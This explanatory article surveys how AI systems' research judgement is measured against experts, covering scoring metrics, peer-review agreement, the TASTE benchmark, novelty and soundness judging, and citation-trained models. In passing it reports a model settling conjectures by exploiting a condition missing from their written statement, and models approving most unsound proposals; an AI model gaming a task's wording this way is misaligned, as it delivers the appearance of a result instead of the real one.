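# Research judgement in AI systems: how it is measured against experts and whether it transfers

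## What research judgement is and how it can be scored

Research judgement is the ability to tell, before anyone does the work, which problems, ideas or approaches deserve effort. Many researchers call it research taste or scientific taste, and tend to think of it as something a scientist picks up slowly, from mentors and from projects that failed. Interest in measuring it has grown because AI systems now turn out hypotheses, experiments and proofs in large numbers, and someone has to decide which of them to follow up. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that the limiting step in science is shifting from writing the next plausible idea to choosing among plausible ideas. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

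Suppose a group is researching jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Two members have each sketched a new method, and the group has to choose one to build. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 test cases of this general kind from conference papers. Each case has a research goal, two competing ideas and a record of which idea did better.

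Choosing between two methods takes different abilities from building the chosen one, which involves writing code, running tests and finding bugs that make the results meaningless. A group can do this well even when the method was never going to work. Inventing the methods takes a third kind of ability. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "taste" to cover both judging and proposing ideas, but not carrying out the research. It defines the two abilities separately. A good judge picks the paper that goes on to receive more citations, and a good proposer comes up with ideas that would receive many. A model could therefore judge well and have no ideas of its own.

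### Value, tractability and outcome

Choosing between the two jailbreaks involves three questions. The first is value, or whether the result would matter, which here depends on whether anybody would learn something from a better jailbreak. The second is tractability, or whether this group can get either method working with the time and computers it has. The third is outcome, or what a given test will show, which here is which method would break more models on the standard tests.

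A tractable problem may have little value. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a budget of $50 per attempt, and the models resolved 147. Adamczewski describes the conjectures as "of uncertain mathematical significance" and thinks that most had received little attention. Someone who could have named those 147 in advance would be a very good judge of tractability but might be unable to judge value.

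Models trained to judge hypotheses show the same split. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses that grew out of the scientists' own preprints. In total, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, each covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue. The team then trained models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. Models trained only on novelty ratings picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so learning to judge novelty made them, if anything, slightly worse at judging feasibility. A single model trained on novelty, feasibility and probability together did as well as the specialised ones, so one model can learn to judge all three, but it needs examples of each.

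A question like "which would you pursue?" therefore combines several judgements. In the same survey, a hypothesis's rated probability of being true mattered more than twice as much to scientists' willingness to pursue it as its novelty or feasibility did, and the preference for safer hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine.

### What counts as the right answer

A judge's score also depends on the reference standard, which is whatever a study counts as the right answer. Four are in common use.

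Expert preference comes closest to the decision that researchers face, because the experts, like the model, judge an idea that nobody has tested. But experts disagree, often widely, and they have biases. The scientists whom Bao and colleagues surveyed were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated them as less novel. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, regardless of how they had rated them.

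Other studies score judgement against the published record. Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same field and period and count the more cited one as better. They acknowledge that some influential papers go nearly unnoticed at first, and that matching cannot fully remove the biases in citation counts. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are not available when a reviewer has to decide. They instead use the tier of the journal that published a paper, which they call only a proxy for quality. Neither measure covers ideas that nobody pursued, because those ideas have no citations and no journal.

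Expert reviewers' scores also agree poorly with later citations. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compares the two for papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose programme Cortes and Lawrence had chaired. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations after seven years was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. Reviewers had some ability to identify papers that would have little impact, but very little ability to tell which of the good ones would matter. The most cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

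Using experimental results as the standard avoids much of this. Wen and colleagues count an idea as the winner if it does better on most of the benchmarks on which the original paper compared the two. But this standard is narrow, because it measures which idea performed better and not how valuable the idea is. It also draws on published papers, so it leaves out failed ideas that were never published, which are the ones a good judge should have warned against.

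A resolved conjecture seems to be the cleanest standard, especially when the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but it still needs care. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Eight already had solutions, three did not state a clear true-or-false question, and the model answered another two by exploiting a condition missing from the written statement, which left 87. A conjecture that remained unsolved is weak evidence, because it shows only that one model did not settle it in about three weeks. Because the model chose the problems itself, the study also did not show how it would rate problems it thought it could not solve.

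### Scoring a choice

When a judge chooses between two ideas, the usual score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which its choice matches the reference standard. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

A language model's choice between two ideas often depends on which one it reads first. Tong et al. and Wen et al. therefore show the model every pair twice, once in each order, and give credit only if it is right both times. On this measure, called order-consistent accuracy, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. Tong et al. measured 5.3% for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters before they trained it. This is far below chance, most likely because the model was mostly answering by position.

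A score of 50% on this measure is hard to interpret. A judge with no knowledge but a fixed, arbitrary preference between any two ideas would score 50%, because its answer never changes with the order. A judge with some knowledge would also score 50% if it contradicted itself on a third of the pairs and got three quarters of the rest right. Wen and colleagues describe models scoring around 50% as no better than random guessing, and compare their system with human experts who answered once per pair. A score of 50% is chance for the experts, but it may not be for the models, depending on how often they contradicted themselves.

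Percentages from tests with different chance levels cannot be compared directly. Gong and colleagues asked their models to place research ideas in one of four tiers, where guessing gets 25%, and their best single model in management research got 59.2%. The same 59.2% in a choice between two ideas would be a feeble result. One can put both on a common scale by asking how much of the distance from chance to perfection the judge has covered:

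(score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, the four-tier result is 0.46 and the pairwise result is 0.18. Formulas of this kind correct only for guessing, so they don't account for how difficult a test's comparisons are. Two papers whose citation counts differ a hundredfold, for example, are easier to tell apart than two with similar counts.

Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to agreement between two judges. It takes the share of cases they agree on, subtracts the share they would agree on by chance given how often each says yes, and divides the result by its largest possible value. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, they would agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.17 means they actually agree on 58.5%.

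Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of expert annotators checked whether individual points in human-written reviews of Nature-family papers were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Two annotators who each mark nine points in ten as correct would agree 82% of the time by chance, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures.

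### Scoring a stated probability

A judge may also give a probability, such as an 80% chance that a conjecture will be resolved. These probabilities can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. Discrimination is the ability to rank likelier successes above less likely ones, regardless of the exact probabilities given. Khaitan and colleagues report three scores that together cover both.

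The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The score combines calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It sorts the forecasts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average forecast and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

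A model might give five conjectures an 80% chance of being solved and another five a 40% chance, then solve two of the first five and none of the second five.

Its ranking is good. Two solved and eight unsolved conjectures make 16 pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture. Each solved conjecture is rated higher than the five unsolved ones at 40% and ties with the three at 80%. With a tie counted as half a point, that gives 6.5 points for each solved conjecture and 13 out of 16 in total, or 81%.

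Its forecasts score badly. They add up to six expected solutions, but there were only two. In the Brier score, the two successes at 80% contribute 0.04 each, the three failures at 80% contribute 0.64 each, and the five failures at 40% contribute 0.16 each. These total 2.8, or an average of 0.28 over the ten conjectures. Forecasting 20% every time would have given a better score of 0.16. The ECE is 0.4, because the conjectures rated at 80% succeeded 40% of the time and those rated at 40% never did, a gap of 0.4 in both groups.

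| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, saying 80% and 40% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Someone saying 20% every time | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The model with its numbers cut to 40% and 0% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.81 |

The forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide where to start. The overconfident model is useful if its numbers are read as a ranking. Cutting them to 40% and 0% fixes the calibration without changing the ranking, although only someone with a record of past results would know how far to cut. Khaitan and colleagues found this pattern on their 87 conjectures, where the average forecast was 62%, the success rate was 10% and the AUROC was 0.71.

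### How far human reviewers agree

Many studies compare AI judges with people, so we need to know how well people judge research. The best general evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge finished papers. This should be easier than judging untested ideas, because a finished paper reports its results.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Among the studies that reported kappa, the average was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). Larger studies tended to find less agreement between reviewers, which suggests that the published average, if anything, overstates it.

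Some researchers think that kappa understates agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of a German medical journal, compares kappa with an alternative coefficient and calls for reconsidering the view that peer review is unreliable. The case of the lopsided annotations shows that this complaint has some merit. But two experiments at NeurIPS show that the low agreement does not depend on kappa.

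In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent a random tenth of NeurIPS submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%, and each accepted only about half of what the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. This gives a kappa of about 0.35, which is higher than for single journal reviewers, as expected when whole committees discuss each paper. Even so, the other committee would have rejected 50.6% of the accepted papers.

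The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common. This is troubling for research judgement because choosing a direction usually means finding the few best ideas, not weeding out the bottom half.

Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Once leniency was removed, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. In a survey run alongside the 2021 experiment, co-authors also disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. The median author was overconfident too, putting the chance of acceptance at around 70% when about 26%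 of papers got in.

More recent figures for reviewer agreement are no higher. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted reviewing, reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa but suited to ratings on a scale, of between 0.18 and 0.37 for human reviewers at two large machine-learning conferences. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a model to five years of first-round ratings at one of these conferences, ICLR. The estimated correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. In their simulation, if fresh reviewers repeated the 2027 selection, 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random.

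Agreement declined because the papers drew closer together. Between 2023 and 2025, fewer were clear accepts and more were near the threshold, so the same differences of opinion decided more cases. Reviewers' scores for the same paper did not spread any wider. Agreement therefore depends on the papers being judged as much as on the reviewers.

### What this does to "human level"

The human level is therefore not a fixed threshold. Bao and colleagues compared reviewers' preferences across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two independent reviewers favour the same paper of a pair 61.0% of the time. In the simplest case, reviewers share an underlying view, and each departs from it independently and equally often. Then 61% agreement implies that each reviewer matches the shared view on about 73% of pairs. If a single reviewer's preference supplied the right answer, a model that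 reproduced the shared view perfectly would also score only 73%. A model that scored 65% would look only slightly better than a second reviewer, who would score 61%, yet it would match the shared view on about 82% of pairs. Noisy labels compress the range of scores, so a difference of a few points near the human level can reflect a large difference in ability.

Models and experts must also be compared on the same task, and often they are not. Bao and colleagues conclude that their trained models, which scored between 62% and 69% in biology, exceed agreement between reviewers. But the models were predicting how one scientist had rated short hypotheses, while the reviewers were comparing whole papers. Expert agreement also depends on how the labels are selected. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton's benchmark of AI safety proposals, agreement between experts rose from 53% to 77% after discussion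 and heavy filtering, whereas Gong and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05 within their panels of management researchers.

Greater agreement among experts does not guarantee better judgement. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes that follow discussion among ICLR reviewers, without adding new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but for 2025 the share of selected papers that deserved their place fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussion does add information, so its effect may be better than in the simulation.

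Wen and colleagues compared expert judgements with experimental results. They put each of 45 pairs of ideas to a panel of five specialists. Individual specialists sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins. The majority picked the idea that had done better in the experiments in 48.9% of the pairs.

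## Agreement with panels of expert researchers

Some fields have little to rely on except experts' preferences, even though these may be a poor guide to how experiments turn out. Much AI safety research deals with risks from systems that nobody has built yet, so often no experiment can settle which of two proposals was better. Baig and colleagues therefore built TASTE, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, to test whether a model can predict which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher prefers. Such a model would be useful even if the researchers were sometimes wrong, because it could replace some of the feedback they now give each other.

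### How TASTE came down to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. They had one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.6, infer a question that might have prompted each proposal, added some questions of their own and kept 45. For each question the model wrote 80 short proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by models, cut these to three, leaving 135 in total.

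Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals, with four researchers on each question. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. For each researcher, Baig and colleagues measured agreement against the two in the other pair, who had scored the same proposals but had not discussed them with that researcher.

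Before discussion, researchers agreed with their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all the revised scores was 49%. Judgements that researchers held strongly before discussion matched their colleagues' 59% of the time, and those they held strongly after discussion matched 68% of the time. Perhaps people who had misread a proposal found out when they talked about it, so those who were still sure afterwards had better reason to be. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, which suggests that the gain did not come from pooling two opinions. However, the figures for strongly held judgements rest on only 44 to 70 comparisons each, so the increase from 59% to 68% could be luck.

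The next filter kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement to 83% but left just 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals for different questions, since every proposal was scored on the same scale. This gave 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared repeatedly, one of them in 40 pairs. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, and agreement on these was 77%.

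The 77% figure is based on separate scores for each proposal, because when two proposals answered different questions, often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues drew each score from researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the person who set the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Seven of the 92 pairs were ties, which left 85. The more usual method counts only pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report that this method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% is probably a little low, because a strict scorer on one proposal and a lenient scorer on the other can reverse a preference they share.

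### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models at general tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the order of the models means little. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is stronger evidence than its 60% score alone. Its score on the pairs rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and its score when rating proposals one at a time rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

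Fable 5 also did much better when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions. It chose correctly in 69% of those 74 pairs, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions told the researchers and the models not to worry about how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. They based their choice on it in 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models gained an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs.

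The 69% somewhat overstates Fable 5's performance because it comes from the version of the test that showed the questions. Without them, the model scored 61% on the same 74 pairs. The researchers' agreement there was 76%.

The wording of the request mattered about as much as the choice of model. In the main test, each model had to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. When the models were asked for their own judgement instead, Opus 5's agreement with the researchers rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%.

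Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' preferences hardly did (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models had rated as more novel (0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42). The models could apparently detect a quality that the researchers liked, but gave it almost no weight in their overall preferences. The researchers may have preferred difficult projects partly because they were told that a proposal did not have to fit the fellowship's four months perfectly.

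### What the filters leave out

Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by main cause. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9%, somebody didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix these mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. These last two kinds are disagreements of research judgement, and filtering for agreement tends to remove the pairs that cause them. A high score on TASTE would therefore show that a model gets the clear cases right.

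Only two of the 50 proposals have the top score and only six have a 4, so the test mostly separates weak proposals from middling ones. The selection may have made the test harder for models than for people, because Opus 4.6 had already filtered out most of the proposals it could identify as poor. It scored 45% on the remaining pairs.

The labels also come from very few people. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, and four of the ten researchers set none. Leaving out the four most common proposals cuts the test to 52 pairs. On those pairs, the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, well within the error on so few pairs.

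The human figure may also understate what people can do. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The reader also pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web.

### Choosing a project's next step

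Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used preferences that researchers had already published. They collected the next steps recommended in 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026. Each of their 80 test cases describes a project's goal and results, then offers two next steps, one from the paper itself and one from a similar paper. One project had trained an AI agent to search biomedical papers. The next step from its own paper was to give the agent tools for methods that scientists use, such as following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

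Eight models, all released in 2025, chose between the two steps in each pair twice, once in each order. Trehan and Chopra call the result author alignment if a model picks the authors' step both times, stable divergence if it picks the alternative both times, and unstable choice if its answer changes with the order. Random guessing would produce these results 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, respectively.

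| Model | Author alignment | Stable divergence | Unstable choice | Average score in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
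| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |

The last column adds half of the unstable choices to the aligned ones, because a model whose answer changes with the order picks the authors' step in one of the two orders. This allows a rough comparison with people, who saw each pair only once. In a pilot with ten participants and 23 of the pairs, people chose the authors' step in 61% of 95 answers. This is within the range of the models' scores, but the participants were not an expert panel. Six of the ten had no degree beyond a bachelor's, and their median experience in machine learning was three years. On one pair, all five people who answered rejected the authors' step.

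Trehan and Chopra do not count a departure from the authors' next step as an error, because that step need not be the best one and the alternative was a real recommendation for a similar project. The departures also look too regular to be noise. At least four models chose the alternative on 24 of the 80 pairs. When Trehan and Chopra reran the divergent cases with small changes to the prompt, the models chose the alternative again in 67% to 80% of them.

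But a model with different preferences should still be able to predict what the authors would prefer. Trehan and Chopra asked seven of the models to do this in the 157 cases where they had diverged from the authors. The models switched to the authors' step in only 11 cases (7%) and stayed with the alternative in 114 (73%), so they were usually wrong about the authors, whether or not the alternative was a good idea. In one of the few clear cases of a different preference, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make a system of cooperating AI agents more reliable over long tasks, because a 90% success rate at each step means only about 35% of ten-step tasks succeed. When asked what the authors would do, it correctly switched to improving the software that coordinates the agents.

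A model could also agree with the authors without good research judgement. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' step resembled the project description more closely than the alternative did, so a program that picked the closer text would score 80% and beat every model. The models don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. About 77% of their stable divergences were in pairs where the authors' step was closer, and such pairs made up 80% of the whole test.

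When the models disagreed with the authors about the next step, they often favoured testing a method at larger scale or in new settings. They chose this 23 times when the authors planned to improve the method and 12 times when the authors planned to apply it. They never chose to improve or apply a method when the authors planned to test it in these ways. Trehan and Chopra caution that they did not count how often each kind of choice was available.

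### Judging novelty

When a model and an expert disagree about an overall preference, it is hard to tell which part of the judgement went wrong. Two other studies from 2026 each test judgements of a single quality, novelty in one and soundness in the other. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both, along with TASTE, as evidence that model judges are not yet reliable.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers. They gave other models the earlier work behind each question and had them write five new questions. In 50 cases, two domain experts and two model judges compared the paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one and said which was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the paper.

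| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts gave the same answer as each other in 60% of cases, and the same answer as a model in 22% to 40%. Because the experts and the models leaned heavily in opposite directions, chance would produce about 50% agreement between experts but only 19% to 36% between an expert and a model. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is about 0.2 between experts and about 0.05 between an expert and a model. The experts' agreement is modest, similar to that of journal reviewers. The models' answers are almost no help in predicting which questions an expert would prefer.

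The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers behind them. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the model judges about this directly, the judges rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues infer that narrowness largely explains the experts' verdicts, because these ratings matched the first expert's choices in 72% to 76% of cases. The case for this explanation is weak, because the ratings matched the second expert's choices in only 46% to 50% of cases, and always choosing the authors' question would have matched both experts more often, in 78% and 56% of cases.

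A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that model judges reward the wrong thing. Sinhahajari and colleagues loosened the instructions so that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions. The two experts agreed that the questions were broader, but Gemini, acting as judge, scored them lower for originality and non-obviousness. The experts still preferred the questions reconstructed from published papers, in 62% and 56% of cases. Those questions had an advantage, because the papers were well cited and the model that reconstructed the questions knew what the papers had gone on to contribute.

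Models can also make new research sound old, even when they correctly judge it to be new. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, used 40 open questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Building the answers mechanically from the model's judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited raised the 8% to 95%.

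Schopf and Färber (2026) found a similar gap between reasoning and verdict in judgements of novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, they collected 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated from 1 to 5, and models often reasoned much as the experts did but gave a different score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six models bunched their scores for the same ideas in the middle of the scale, which makes the few most original ideas harder to find. Zyskind predicted reviewers' scores better by combining several models' written ratings with a rule learned from graded examples, so the ratings evidently contain information that the models' own scores don't capture. It is less clear how well this works on ideas written by AI, because large-scale tests of novelty judges had so far used ideas written by people (*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, 2026).

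### Judging soundness

A proposal is sound if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is true. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 ICLR submissions back into proposals by removing the results. They used only papers whose reviewers had broadly agreed on soundness, and left out those with middling scores. They showed the resulting 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals to 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

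On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The stricter instructions changed how often the models approved proposals, but on average did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound ones rejected, was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 70% with the ordinary instructions, while Opus 4.6 rose from 63% to 69% with the strict ones, so strictness has to be tuned for each model.

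The reviewers who supplied these labels had read whole papers, including the results. They could therefore have labelled a good plan unsound because it was carried out badly, and a model would be right to approve such a plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study does not show how well a second expert would have done.

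Even a system that looks up related papers before judging approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting. Within one family of models, the larger versions approved more unsound proposals than the smaller ones. The models do detect gross errors. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 sound proposals, but only one after Ho and colleagues altered them so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis.

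## Models trained on citations and journal placement

Expert panels yield few examples. Baig and colleagues ended up with 92 pairs of proposals, enough to test a model but far too few to train one. By contrast, there are millions of published papers, most with a citation count and many with a journal, and these data are easy to collect. Two teams have used them to train and test models. Their trained models match or beat far larger ones, and in one case beat a panel of journal editors. How much these results show about research judgement depends on what affects citations and journal placement besides the value of an idea.

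### Learning from pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million preprints released up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, so that neither had much longer to collect citations. They kept a pair if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. In the 1,000 test pairs, the more-cited paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many, so the test pairs are easier on average than the training pairs. None of the papers in the test pairs appeared in training.

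The models, which the team calls Scientific Judge, read two titles, abstracts and dates, write out some reasoning and name the paper they expect to have more citations. Training is by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. Here the model writes eight answers for each pair and gets 1 for each correct choice and 0 for each wrong one. The training method then compares each answer with the other seven:

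advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

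Two further terms keep the training stable. The quantity that training tries to raise, averaged over the eight answers, is

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage) − β × KL

The ratio ρ is the probability the updated model gives to an answer divided by the probability it gave before the update. The clip function holds ρ between 0.80 and 1.25, which removes any benefit from changing a single answer's probability much further in one step. KL measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and β, set at 0.03, is the weight of the penalty for drifting.

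The table gives order-consistent accuracy (right in both orders). The four columns for separate fields show scores after training.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Before training | After training | Computer science | Maths | Physics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 5.3% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 66.7% | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 28.0% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 70.6% | 68.3% |
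| Qwen2.5 (7) | 50.2% | 76.6% | 75.8% | 85.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 58.2% | 79.9% | 80.2% | 86.8% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 63.5% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 86.8% | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 46.3% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 54.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3 (4) | 58.1% | 77.3% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 (30) | 69.7% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training | 81.6% | – | 87.5% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 78.4% |

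Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models score higher, and scores also rise steadily with the amount of training data. But Llama 3.1 scored well below a Qwen2.5 model less than half its size. Every trained model scores highest in maths, even though maths supplies under 5% of the training pairs.

The best trained model leads GPT-5.4 Thinking by 1.1 points, but on 1,000 pairs each score is uncertain by more than two points either way, so this is a tie. The trained model is ahead in maths and physics and behind in computer science. Matching GPT-5.4 Thinking is still a striking result for a fairly small open model, but it also means that a general-purpose model could already do most of this task without special training. A majority vote of three other general models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 84.4%, although probably on the easier measure that shows each pair in only one order.

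### How much of the gain is consistency

Order-consistent accuracy rises when a model makes better choices, but also when its answers stop changing with the order of the papers. This is clearest in the smallest model, which rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. A model with fixed but arbitrary preferences would score 50%, so most of that rise could come from learning to ignore the order. Only the last 12 points must come from knowing something about which papers attract citations.

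For the larger models, the order-consistent score *c* can be used to calculate limits on accuracy when each pair is shown once. The model failed on the remaining 1 − *c* of pairs, either by choosing wrongly in both orders or by changing its answer. If it chose wrongly both times on all of these, its single-order accuracy would be *c*. If it changed its answer on all of them, it would be right in half the showings, and its accuracy would be *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. The best model's single-order accuracy was therefore between 69.7% and 84.9% before training and between 82.7% and 91.4% afterwards.

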